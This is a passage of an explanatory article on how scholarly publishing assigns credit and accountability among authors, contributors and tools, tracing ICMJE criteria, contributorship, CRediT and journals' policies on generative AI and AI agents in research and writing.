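# Author, contributor or tool: assigning credit and accountability when AI systems do substantive work

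## How does scholarly publishing separate authors, contributors and tools?

In scholarly publishing, authors are the people who take credit for a work and agree to answer for it. Their names appear in the byline, under the title. Contributors are everyone who did part of the work, whether or not they qualify as authors. Papers usually thank those who aren't authors by name at the end. Tools are the instruments people used, such as a microscope, a statistics program or a reference manager. Researchers describe the important ones in the methods section so that others can repeat the work. Tools get no credit, and if a calculation turns out to be wrong, the person who ran the program has to explain it.

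Tools were long easy to tell from contributors because no tool wrote papers. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text or computer code on request. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. For example, it can search the literature, write and run a program, and use the output to choose what to run next. Agents now do work that used to make a person a contributor or an author. Journals have responded by adapting rules they wrote for people, which editors and researchers were already disputing decades before the first chatbot.

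### Four purposes of a byline

The list of names under a paper's title gives credit, assigns accountability, roughly describes who did the work, and shows who has rights in the text. Readers rarely notice that these are separate purposes, because on a single-author paper all four apply to the same person.

Of the purposes authorship serves, researchers care most about credit. Universities hire and promote on publications, and funders consider them when awarding grants. Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal the BMJ, calls authorship "the coinage of academia" in *The Death of the Author and the Birth of the Contributor?* (2020), a reprinted book chapter. He adds that editors worry more about accountability, because they want to know who will explain the data if someone doubts them. He compares putting one's name on a paper to signing a cheque.

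Copyright ownership gets less attention. In *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, the Council of Science Editors, a professional body for journal editors, notes that medical journals usually expect authors to assign them the copyright or grant a licence. A journal therefore needs signatures from people who have rights to assign or license. The Council adds that AI tools can neither hold nor transfer copyright.

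Bylines are worst at describing who did what. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* that economists often list authors alphabetically, while biologists use the order to show how much each person did. In biomedical journals the first author usually did the most, and the last is often the senior scientist. A reader from another field can't tell this from the byline. Bylines also don't always match who is later credited with the work. The 1922 paper reporting that pancreatic extract lowered a diabetic patient's blood sugar had five authors. John Macleod, who headed the department where the work took place and shared the following year's Nobel Prize for it, was not one of them, though they thanked him at the end of the paper.

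### The four ICMJE criteria

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors who first published shared guidance for manuscripts in 1979. Smith, a former member, describes the group as self-appointed, without a constitution, funds or leaders. Its authority came partly from the fact that nobody else was defining authorship and partly from its members' power to enforce a definition in their own journals. Journals well outside medicine now refer authors to its guidance. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the ICMJE recommends that an author should have:

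1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. given final approval to the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part receive proper investigation and an answer.

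An author must meet all four criteria, though the first two can each be met in more than one way. Someone who designed a trial but never looked at the manuscript does not qualify, nor does someone who wrote every sentence but had no part in the design or the data. Someone who wrote nothing can still qualify if they did substantial work on the study, reviewed the draft critically, approved it and accepted accountability.

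The ICMJE also says that everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to review, revise and approve the draft, so a team may not keep a colleague off the byline by refusing to show it to them. In effect, a substantial contribution to the research gives a person a claim to authorship, and the other criteria are mostly things they must then agree to do.

People who do not meet all four of the ICMJE's authorship criteria belong in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did. The ICMJE lists raising money, general supervision of a research group, writing assistance, language editing and proofreading as examples of work that does not by itself earn authorship. It advises editors to require the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal, to get written permission from everyone the paper thanks, because readers may think those people endorse the results.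 Chatbots cannot be authors under the ICMJE's rules because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

Smith recounts a 1996 survey at Newcastle's medical school that asked academics of every rank about the authorship criteria, of which there were then three. Most agreed that there should be criteria. Five people could name all three, and one person knew that an author had to meet all of them. When the interviewers explained the criteria, most respondents accepted each one individually but thought it unreasonable to require all three. Junior researchers in particular felt that the rules favoured people with ideas over people who spent twelve hours a day in the laboratory.

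The Council of Science Editors also considers the ICMJE criteria impractical for some modern research teams. It prefers a looser version for journals in all fields, which McNutt and colleagues (2018) set out in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*. Under their version, a person can qualify through any one of design, data, analysis, creating new software for the study, or drafting. Approval and accountability are still required, but authors are personally accountable only for their own contributions and promise to see that questions about the rest get resolved. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, says all definitions of authorship have two requirements in common, a substantial contribution and accountability for it.

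### Paid medical writers

The difference between these rules matters most for a person who writes the paper and does little else. For decades, drug companies and specialist agencies have hired professional writers to turn a medical study's results into a manuscript, which the researchers then read, change and approve. This is the closest older arrangement to a scientist having a language model write the first draft.

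Under the ICMJE's criteria, someone who only helps with the writing belongs in the acknowledgements. A writer who also helps interpret the data and accepts the remaining duties of authorship can qualify as an author. Some journals that follow this approach also ask who paid the writer.

*Neurology*, the journal of the American Academy of Neurology, took the opposite course. In 2007 its editors came across several cases in which companies had written papers and then invited academics to be paid "guest authors", as Patricia Baskin, the journal's executive editor, recalls in Science Editor's *Authorship and Contributorship*. The editors changed their rules so that anyone who designed the study, analysed or interpreted its data, or drafted or revised the manuscript counted as an author. Each author was accountable for their own part, not the whole article. Baskin and Gross (2011) explain in *Honorary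 and ghost authorship* that anyone paid to write the first draft or respond to reviewers' comments had to be on the byline. A Neurology (2018) authorship agreement still gave the policy's purpose as exposing commercial influence.

Baskin and Gross defend the rule by arguing that a first draft sets the intellectual framework for every later revision. Its writer decides which result comes first, which comparison looks natural and how much space each weakness gets. They conclude that readers should see the writer's name and financial interests, as they do everyone else's. Smith disagrees, comparing a professional writer to a statistician, a specialist whose help is fine so long as the authors declare it. Smith's reason is that a scientific paper should plainly state what researchers did and found. Smith concedes that the introduction and discussion leave more room for slant, and would cut them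 drastically.

So the disagreement is about whether drafting is part of the thinking. Smith's comparison seems about right for a methods section. It is much weaker for a discussion section, where choosing how to word a finding is hard to separate from interpreting it, and the ICMJE lists interpretation as a substantial contribution. *Neurology*'s byline gives readers more information about who shaped the text, but its drawback is that no one named there necessarily takes responsibility for the entire paper. Both sides agree that concealing the writer is wrong.

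### How credit and accountability came apart

The people who get credit for a paper are supposed to be the ones who answer for it, but this has often not been the case. The Council of Science Editors distinguishes several abuses. Teams add guest authors because their names might help the paper get published. Honorary or gift authors have only a weak connection to the study, such as heading the department. Ghost authors did real work but are not named in the paper, often because they work for a company with an interest in the result. Gift authors therefore get credit for research they cannot answer for, and no one can question ghost authors about the research they influenced.

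The ICMJE wrote its first criteria in 1985, largely because of gift authorship. Leash, in *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* (1997), traces the decision to two fraud cases of the 1980s. John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, both young medical researchers, had published many fraudulent papers that listed colleagues as authors, including some who had taken no real part. When the papers were questioned, several colleagues who had welcomed the credit disowned them.

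The criteria did not stop the practice. Leash describes a 1994 survey of 200 papers, each with at least four authors, that asked each first author what everyone on the byline had contributed. According to the 184 who replied, 26% of the authors had done nothing substantial towards conceiving, designing, analysing, interpreting, writing or revising the work, and 6% had made no substantial contribution even when tasks such as collecting data and providing resources were counted. First authors may have had reasons to play down their colleagues' share, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but later audits of leading medical journals found the same kind of problem. Baskin and Gross report that 29% of articles had honorary or ghost authors in 1996, and 21% in 2008.

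Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, thought the category of author was itself the problem. He presented an alternative at a conference of editors and researchers in Nottingham in 1996, and published it in JAMA the following year with Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel. In their system, now called contributorship, contributors would replace authors. Everyone who had "added usefully to the work" would be a contributor, and the paper would state what each of them had done. Because a list of specialists might leave nobody in charge, one or more contributors would also act as guarantors, who would oversee and double-check the project and answer for all of it before and after publication.

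The BMJ adopted a version within weeks. In *Authorship is dying*, Smith (1997) announced that the journal would list contributors and guarantors for original research if the researchers wanted this, and print traditional author lists if they did not. *The Lancet* had already begun listing contributors, but not guarantors. Smith thought this was a mistake because nobody had been willing to take responsibility for many fraudulent papers.

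But Smith doubted that any guarantor could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics. He suggested that the guarantor might not need to have contributed much. The person who hired the researchers could fill the role, much as a government minister answers for a department without reading every file. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel had tied accountability to close personal knowledge of the work, whereas the BMJ's guarantor could rely on having chosen good people and set up good systems. Smith later admitted that this might revive the custom of heads of department putting their names on everything.

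Others wanted to keep the byline but adjust it. In 1998 the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth proposed that biomedical journals separate responsibility for a paper from credit for it. Friedman (1998), in *A New Standard for Authorship*, suggested adding a checklist of contributions to the copyright form that every author already had to sign. Journals would then publish the checklist.

Smith found that early contributorship statements often left out work that somebody must have done, and some credited nobody with writing the paper. Critics had predicted the opposite problem, endless lists in the style of film credits.

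The ICMJE accepted part of the idea. After the Nottingham meeting, it added a sentence saying that editors may ask authors to describe their contributions and may publish the descriptions. It now strongly encourages journals to adopt contributorship policies, but it has kept authorship and its criteria, arguing that a description of who did what doesn't settle how much a person must do to count as an author. Researchers who gave up authorship for a more accurate label would also be at a disadvantage, because appointment committees count the papers that carry a candidate's name. Kiermer and colleagues note that there is still no reliable way to make these committees consider contributors who are not authors.

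The ICMJE changed what it asked of each author in return for credit more than once. Smith used to explain the early rule with a story in which the lead author suddenly falls ill when due to fly to Acapulco to present the study. Anyone who could get on the plane that day, give the talk and answer every question was an author. By 2000 the committee had relaxed this rule and asked authors to take public responsibility only for "appropriate portions" of the content, with one or more of them vouching for the whole.

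In August 2013 the ICMJE added the fourth criterion for authorship, accountability for all aspects of the work. Editors investigating possible misconduct had been hearing from authors who said, in effect, that they had not worked on that part and the editor should ask someone else. ICMJE (2013) told authors that any problem with a paper was now by definition their problem. A clinician need not be able to redo the biostatistics, but has to know who did them, have good reason to trust that person, and help to get an answer if a question comes up. Alfonso (2019), in *Authorship*, distinguishes responsibility, the obligation to carry out a task properly, from accountability, the duty to justify the result to others and bear the consequences. Responsibility can stay with whoever has the task, but after 2013 every author shared accountability.

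Opinion has since moved towards a middle position. Kiermer and colleagues, a group that includes editors from *Nature* and JAMA, insist that credit and accountability are inseparable, but concede that it may be unrealistic to expect every author of a large study to answer for all of it. They would require at least one named person to answer for the whole study, which is effectively the role of a guarantor.

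### CRediT

The call for better descriptions eventually led to a common format, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). It was introduced in 2015, became a formal American standard in 2022, and lists 14 roles. Authors assign each participant all the roles that apply and leave out any roles that do not fit the project. Several people can share a role.

| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas; forming or developing the overall research goals |
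| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining research data |
| Formal analysis | Applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to the data |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining financial support |
| Investigation | Performing experiments or collecting data and evidence |
| Methodology | Developing or designing methods; creating models |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the research |
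| Resources | Providing materials, patients, samples, instruments or computing |
| Software | Writing and testing programs |
| Supervision | Oversight and leadership, including mentoring |
| Validation | Checking that results and other outputs can be reproduced |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays of data |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft |
| Writing – review and editing | Critical review, commentary or revision |

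A team can also describe each person's contribution to a shared role as lead, equal or supporting. This is not part of the standard, and publishers decide whether to ask for it. NISO, the American standards organisation that hosts CRediT, says the taxonomy is not meant to define who is an author, and it recommends giving roles to people in the acknowledgements too. CRediT therefore serves only the descriptive purpose of the byline and leaves credit, accountability and ownership to other rules. None of the 14 roles corresponds to a guarantor. Supervision comes nearest, but overseeing the work does not commit a supervisor to answer for it.

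Many journals use CRediT, though far from all. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that 848,841 documents used CRediT roles in 2024, or 22.5% of that year's research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, requires CRediT in all its journals, while many other publishers leave it optional. Many publishers collect the roles only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, which readers can see but databases cannot easily count. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, planned to add CRediT to its records in 2026, which should make the roles easier to count.

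CRediT's roles have not changed since 2015. Hosseini and colleagues, all members of the committee that maintains CRediT, list the growing use of AI among the changes in research since then and agree that the roles need an update. They say the committee has not made one partly because proposals for new roles vary so much between disciplines that no single list could satisfy everybody, and because a longer or frequently changing list would be harder to use across fields. The more important reason, they say, is that a revision takes coordination, governance and money that the committee does not currently have. In the same month, Kiermer and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the committee, urged regular reviews of CRediT.

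AI appears only once in the committee's new list of example tasks, under Formal analysis, where a person might apply AI and machine learning models to predict outcomes. In that example, the model is a tool and the person who applies it gets the role. The examples do not cover an AI system that chose the analysis itself.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher sets a question, and an AI agent proposes the hypothesis, writes the code, runs five analyses and drafts the paper. The researcher reruns two of the analyses, edits the draft and approves it for submission.

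If a hired assistant had done the agent's share of the work, proposing the hypothesis and running the analyses would easily have met the ICMJE's first criterion, and writing the draft would have met the second. The researcher would then have had to offer the assistant the chance to approve the paper and accept accountability, and so become an author. At *Neurology*, writing the draft would have been enough to make a paid writer an author. Because an AI agent did the work, the researcher is the only author, and no person has rerun the three analyses.

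## How have journals changed their rules for generative AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By mid-January 2023, several papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) listed it as an author. Leading journals almost immediately prohibited this, and they still do. They have been less consistent about how much of the work AI may do on a paper with only human authors, and how much of that use the authors must disclose.

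### The first rules

*Nature* announced in a January 2023 editorial that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a program cannot be. It also required researchers who used a language model to say so in the methods or acknowledgements.

*Science* went much further later that month, when its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that papers could not contain text, figures or images produced by AI tools, and that the journal would treat a breach as misconduct, like plagiarism or doctored images. Thorp argued that authors certify their work as original, and text from ChatGPT is not. The only exception was for data that researchers had deliberately generated with AI as part of a study.

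This near-ban lasted less than ten months. In November 2023 the *Science* journals began accepting AI help with research and writing. Authors had to disclose it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and give the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods. AI still could not be an author, and AI-generated images still needed an editor's permission.

Computer scientists moved in a similar direction. For its 2023 meeting, ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, barred text written entirely by a language model unless it was part of an experiment, but let authors use a model to polish their own sentences. By 2025 NeurIPS, a conference of similar standing, let authors use any tool. They had to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and did not have to declare help with writing. arXiv, the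 main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, told authors in January 2023 to report significant use of text generators, take full responsibility for everything in the paper and not list the tools as authors.

Much computer science first appears at workshops, and *CEUR-WS Policy on AI-Assisting Tools* (Salatino, Fornari and Zdravkovic, 2024) contains a standard declaration for a publisher of workshop proceedings. In it, authors state that they reviewed and edited the AI tool's output as needed and take full responsibility for the content. The publisher built the declaration into its document templates, so authors see it while they are still writing.

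The most influential early text for journals in general came from COPE (2023), which published its position on 13 February, joining the World Association of Medical Editors and the JAMA network in ruling out AI authors. Its main reason was that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. COPE added that a tool has no legal standing, so it cannot state whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. None of these reasons depends on how much of the work the tool did, so by COPE's reasoning a more capable model would still not qualify as an author.

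COPE also asked authors who used AI tools to write, make images, or collect and analyse data to disclose which tool they used and how, in the methods section or its equivalent. Authors remained liable for any breach of publication ethics, even in passages an AI tool had produced.

### From a clause to a section at the ICMJE

The ICMJE first addressed chatbots in May 2023, in a clause in its authorship guidance. It expanded this guidance in January 2026, announcing a new Section V on AI in publishing (ICMJE, 2026). The rule for authors barely changed. According to *Use of AI by Authors*, they should describe in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper how they used AI, and should still not list chatbots as authors.

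ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* mostly adds rules for people other than authors. Editors, reviewers and publishers must also disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose, and they should not upload a manuscript to a system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have given explicit permission. Authors may not cite an AI system as the author of a source. Every journal should have an AI policy that follows these principles.

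The ICMJE does not say how much of a study AI may do. Its *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes checking spelling and grammar as generally acceptable, but leaves content generation for editors to consider "in the context of the work". It tells editors to ask authors about AI use and warns that some will not admit to it. An editor could therefore either accept or reject a paper that an agent mostly wrote and still follow the ICMJE's guidance.

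### Springer Nature's risk framework

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and many other journals, tried to fill that gap in 2026. Its short earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ruled out language models as authors, asked researchers to document their use in the methods, banned most AI-generated images and told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI tools. It exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration, which the publisher defined as improving the readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone of text a person had written. The exemption did not cover what it called autonomous content creation.

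The new framework sorts AI uses by risk, regardless of the tool, and applies to authors, reviewers and editors. The categories below come from *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary dated August 2026.

| Level | What it covers | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Help with expression, organisation or efficiency that adds no new intellectual content | Polishing language; translation; suggesting a structure; comparing methodological options; stress-testing research questions; cleaning data and removing duplicates | Permitted; disclosure "enhances trust" |
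| Amber | Help that may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis, under human control | Suggesting analyses or experiments; recommending statistical tests; finding patterns in exploratory data; comparing results with the literature; drafting explanatory summaries; extensive copy editing | Permitted with verification, human oversight and disclosure |
| Red | Opaque use, or use that replaces accountable human work | Presenting AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human-derived; inventing data or citations; undisclosed AI reasoning at the core of the research; naming AI as an author; handing peer review to a model; photorealistic images | Not permitted |

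Sorting uses by risk helps authors more than just telling them to be transparent, because it at least shows which uses need checking. But some of the categories are hard to separate. "Comparing methodological options" is green and suggesting a methodological approach is amber, and a researcher could easily go from one to the other in a single conversation. Data cleaning looks out of place in green, since a model that discards the wrong records can change a study's result even if it writes none of the paper.

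Springer Nature is also inconsistent about conclusions. Its press release of 10 September, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026), gives "using AI to generate conclusions" as an example of what the publisher "continues" not to permit. The red category prohibits only generating conclusions *and presenting them as human-derived*, which suggests that an author may use an AI-generated conclusion if the paper discloses it. A core principle in the summary, that AI "must not determine conclusions", falls between the two because it seems to allow AI to suggest a conclusion as long as a person decides. The earlier policy had no rule on conclusions, so it is unclear what the publisher was continuing.

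The wording written for authors should count for more than the press release, and it contains no outright ban. But authors should not rely too heavily on that difference. The principles listed further down the same publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* include not using AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data, and reaching a conclusion is mostly interpretation. The safest course under all these texts is to treat a model's conclusion as a suggestion, work out independently whether the data support it, and declare that it came from a model.

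AI copy editing is no longer exempt from disclosure. Authors should now declare it, along with other AI help with the manuscript, in an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. They should describe AI used in the research itself in the methods and refer readers there in the declaration. The guidance also asks for tool versions, dates of use, prompts and the extent of AI's contribution.

### Should authors declare help with their prose?

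Whether authors must disclose using AI to edit their language is one of the points publishers disagree about most. Elsevier updated its rules in the same month as Springer Nature and kept an exemption for basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but authors should declare substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). John Benjamins, a linguistics publisher, updated its *AI policy* in November 2026 and lets authors correct their language with AI without disclosing it.

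Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues originally supported mandatory disclosure of AI use because it would stop researchers taking credit for a machine's work, help readers evaluate the paper and its claims, and let editors check that a submission followed their policies. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), they argue that these reasons apply less and less to writing assistance as the tools improve and more scientists use them.

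A rule that covers every use of AI is practical because nobody has to decide when polishing becomes rewriting, but it also leads careful authors to declare trivial things. *JCI*, a journal of medical research, and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now require an AI disclosure statement in every paper. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which announced the rule, includes its own statement, disclosing that one author had used Google searches, which come with AI overviews, on 2 October. If every paper carries a statement like that, readers will soon ignore them.

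### Policies that permit most uses

Jackson and colleagues assume that many, if not most, of their authors already use AI for experimental design, data analysis, literature searches, writing or figures. They say there should be no "penalty" for using it. Authors must name the tools and what they used them for, and verify whatever the tools produced.

Elsevier is similarly permissive about text. Zhang says AI can help with tasks such as summarising literature, identifying research gaps and generating ideas, as long as the manuscript reflects the authors' own analysis. Authors name the tool and its purpose in a separate declaration, and they describe any AI used in the research itself in the methods, in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

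The publisher is much stricter about images. Authors may use AI for flow charts, timelines and diagrams of an experiment, but they may use it to plot data only if the plot comes directly from the data by a method they report. They may not use it to create or alter microscope images, radiology scans or other primary records of their observations, and they may not make graphical abstracts with general-purpose image generators. This makes sense because readers can use an image to check what the text says about a tissue sample, but they usually have nothing they can use to check the image.

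PLOS asks for more detail than most publishers about how authors checked a tool's output. Its *Ethical Publishing Practice* requires authors to name each tool, describe how they used it and evaluated the validity of its output, and state which parts of the study or article it affected. They must also make sure that every statement of a hypothesis, result, interpretation or conclusion represents their own ideas. It is unclear how this applies to a researcher who adopts a model's hypothesis, because the idea is theirs in the sense that they now believe it, but they did not have it first. Authors who break the rules risk rejection or retraction, and PLOS may inform their university.

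PLOS revised its AI policy in 2026. According to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*, PLOS brought together its rules for authors, editors and reviewers, added answers to common questions and clarified what authors must disclose. In *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, an editorial written for the journal's staff editors, Routledge (2026) told the journal's authors on 2 December that the changes were a matter of context and clarity.

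Other publishers loosened older restrictions. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service, reported that the American Physical Society changed its rules in June 2026. Until then, authors could use AI only to polish, condense and lightly edit text, and had to disclose even those uses. The society now accepts a wider range of uses and, like PLOS, asks authors how they verified the output.

The Open Library of Humanities, a publisher of free-to-read journals, now accepts AI as part of a research method if authors declare it adequately, according to its *AI policy*. Its earlier policy seemed to forbid a project that had used a machine-learning system on thousands of novels to find out whether time in fiction had sped up over history, even though the researchers had declared the system as part of their method. One of the publisher's editors described the project in its *AI Policy Editorial Consultation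 Report* (2026).

### Journals that restrict AI

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) took the opposite approach in October 2026. Its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), "strongly discourages" authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarise other people's work and standard positions. It also discourages using AI to improve readability or organisation, because editors and referees would rather see the author's own phrasing. The more a paper uses AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject it without review.

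Authors may use AI at an early stage to draw up a reading list. They may also be able to use it when the paper is about AI, or for technical work such as code for a formal model. They must declare any use, and undeclared use may lead to retraction.

The journal gives three reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI, and its abilities are changing fast, so for now the editors think it less risky to be too strict than too lenient. They also regard philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. This last reason goes well beyond COPE's. A correct and fully checked argument from a model would still be worth less to this journal, because no person had come to understand something by working it out. A medical editor could hardly apply this reasoning to a drug trial, because patients benefit from a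 true result however the researchers reached it.

BJPS also has unusually detailed rules on documentation. It requires a statement straight after the abstract and, for anything more complicated than translation, a full account of the tool, the dates and the exact wording of the prompts, so that readers can reconstruct the steps. That suits a conversation with a chatbot, but an agent may take hundreds of unprompted steps after a single instruction, and readers would learn little about those steps from the instruction's exact wording.

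The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) adopted its first AI policy in July 2026, limiting AI's share of the work. Two editors, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel, introduced it in an editorial that, as the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, shows, opened by disclosing their use of a grammar checker. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' contribution must clearly outweigh that of generative AI. A paper does not meet this requirement if the AI's contribution would have made a human a co-author. Editors are to judge this by good practice in legal scholarship.

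Akira Kato criticised that comparison in *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), arguing that legal scholars have no clear practice to borrow. They have never agreed when a research assistant deserves co-authorship rather than a line of thanks, and even gathering the literature takes judgement about what is relevant. Kato cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's advice to discuss co-authorship with assistants from the start, which suggests that an outsider cannot easily settle it afterwards. Kato also thinks the analogy is fragile because the policy uses the word "intellectual" only for the human side. Finally, Kato argues that a high or unclear threshold, combined with compulsory disclosure and possibly severe sanctions, could hold back a necessary change in scholarly work.

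The practical objection is a good one. Medical editors have spent four decades defining a substantial contribution and still disagree about paid writers. A test that depends on that definition will leave honest authors guessing, and authors, who are best placed to apply it, want to be published. Still, EJIL's policy addresses whether the author contributed enough to the paper, which a disclosure rule does not. Not everyone found the policy excessive. Niccolò Ridi, also writing on EJIL: Talk!, called it "wisely narrow".

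Restrictive policies are most common in fields where writing is a large part of the scholarship. In the summer of 2026 the editors of two international relations journals, *Cooperation and Conflict* and *Security Dialogue*, started a joint commitment called IA over AI, for "Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence". It now lists 35 journals, which promise to value human intellectual labour over AI in what they accept but keep their own detailed policies. The philosophy journal *Ethics* does not allow AI as an author or co-author. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reported that the journal reserves the right to ban people who break its rules from submitting or reviewing.

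### Rules for reviewers

Many journals that let authors use AI freely restrict its use by reviewers. Reviewers receive unpublished manuscripts in confidence, and an AI company might keep whatever they upload. Jackson and colleagues forbid reviewers to use AI even in a private system, because what the tool retains from a manuscript could influence its later answers to that reviewer. They cite two disputes from autumn 2026 in which researchers suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work, which the companies denied. The editors also want the reviewer's own opinion, since they could ask an AI for its opinion themselves.

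According to a comparison on the PLOS blog, *Science* also forbids AI in peer review. PLOS and the publisher Wiley let reviewers use it to translate or edit comments they have already written. Springer Nature has relaxed its position and now lets reviewers use secure or institutionally approved tools, but they may not delegate their judgement to them. BJPS does not let referees put a manuscript into any AI system, including Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text.

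### Where the policies agree and differ

The policies allow only people to be authors and hold them responsible for everything in the paper, including what a machine produced. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* surveyed 97 journals whose guidelines mention AI. All 97 prohibited AI authors and 96 required disclosure of AI use. Ninety-three allowed AI help with writing, and 77 allowed AI-generated content while 16 prohibited it. Thirty-seven allowed AI-generated images, 39 prohibited them and 21 had no rule. A journal's impact factor, rank or publisher did not predict its policy.

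| Policy | Who may be an author | Uses barred to authors | What to declare, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | People only | No specific use | How they used AI, in the cover letter and the relevant section of the paper |
| *Springer Nature journal policies* | People only | Red uses, such as passing off AI conclusions as human | Research use in the methods; writing help, including copy editing, in a declaration at the end |
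| Zhang (Elsevier) | People only | Inventing data; altering primary images; AI graphical abstracts from general-purpose tools | Research use in the methods; writing help beyond basic checks in a separate declaration; AI images also in the caption |
| PLOS | People whose own work and ideas the article reports | Fabricating or misrepresenting data | Tools, uses, checks and affected parts, in a dedicated section of the methods |
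| Jackson and colleagues (*JCI*) | People only | No specific use | Tools and tasks, in a disclosure statement |
| BMJ | "Natural persons" only | No specific use | Which tool, why and how, in the contributor section; research use also in the methods |
| BJPS | People only | None outright; arguments, summaries and polishing risk rejection | All use, after the abstract; prompts and dates in an appendix or supplement if complex |
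| EJIL: Talk! (on EJIL) | People only | A share of the work that would make a human a co-author | Use of generative AI |

Journals differ even more than the table shows on where to declare AI use. According to RheumNow, a medical news site, JAMA wants the declaration in the acknowledgements. Stanford Law Review's *Vol. 79 SLR AI Policy* (2026) has authors disclose significant use in a footnote attached to their names, and warns that authors who cite invented sources may lose their acceptance. A declaration in the methods section presents AI as a tool. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* policy has authors describe AI in the "contributor" section, so it appears alongside the people who did the work, although the BMJ still says that only humans can be authors.

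### What three journals would require in the invented example

In the invented example, an agent did everything from the hypothesis to the first draft, and the researcher reran two of its five analyses and edited the text.

*JCI* could publish it. The researcher would name the agent and list its tasks in the disclosure statement, and should not be penalized for having used it. Jackson and colleagues hold authors responsible for verifying AI output, so the researcher ought to check the other three analyses before submitting, but readers couldn't tell from the required statement whether that had happened. PLOS and the American Physical Society would be more likely to find out, because they ask how authors checked the output. A list of tasks also wouldn't show how the agent chose that hypothesis over others. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026)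 objects to this kind of omission.

Using the hypothesis would be acceptable at a Springer Nature journal if the paper disclosed where it came from, and a red use if it did not. The methods section would need to describe the analyses, and the researcher would probably have to check all five, since the framework requires verification of new intellectual content. The draft is the bigger problem because the publisher tells authors not to have AI write entire manuscripts, and editing one afterwards may not satisfy that guidance. The researcher would do better to write the paper afresh and use the agent's version as notes.

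EJIL would almost certainly reject the paper, even if it were a statistical study of court judgments, which the journal might otherwise consider. A human assistant who had done the agent's share would have a strong claim to be a co-author, even by the vague standards of legal scholarship, so the paper fails the journal's test. Declaring all of the agent's work or rerunning the other three analyses would not help, because the agent would still have contributed the idea and the draft.

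## Can an AI system meet the conditions of authorship?

Publishers agree that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. That reason combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others. The ICMJE's four authorship criteria help separate these claims, because an AI agent plausibly meets two of the criteria.

### The agent and the four criteria

In the invented example, the agent proposed the hypothesis, ran five analyses and wrote the draft. Some researchers doubt that such work is a substantial contribution. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, cites commentators who think that agents can handle routine tasks but lack human creativity, insight and judgement. Recent results make this view hard to maintain. In May 2026, for example,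 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a case that Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses. The ICMJE has also never required creativity, and a person who only collected the data can meet its contribution criterion.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) notes in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that scholars already ask language models for objections to an argument they plan to make, and then for rebuttals to those objections. A person who provided good objections and rebuttals would earn co-authorship in some fields.

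The agent also seems to meet the drafting criterion, because it produced a draft and the ICMJE asks only that somebody draft the paper or review it critically. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that a chatbot cannot assert anything, because it has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions. On their view, the agent's draft contains no claims until the researcher adopts it. This objection has more force against approval and accountability, which are both commitments.

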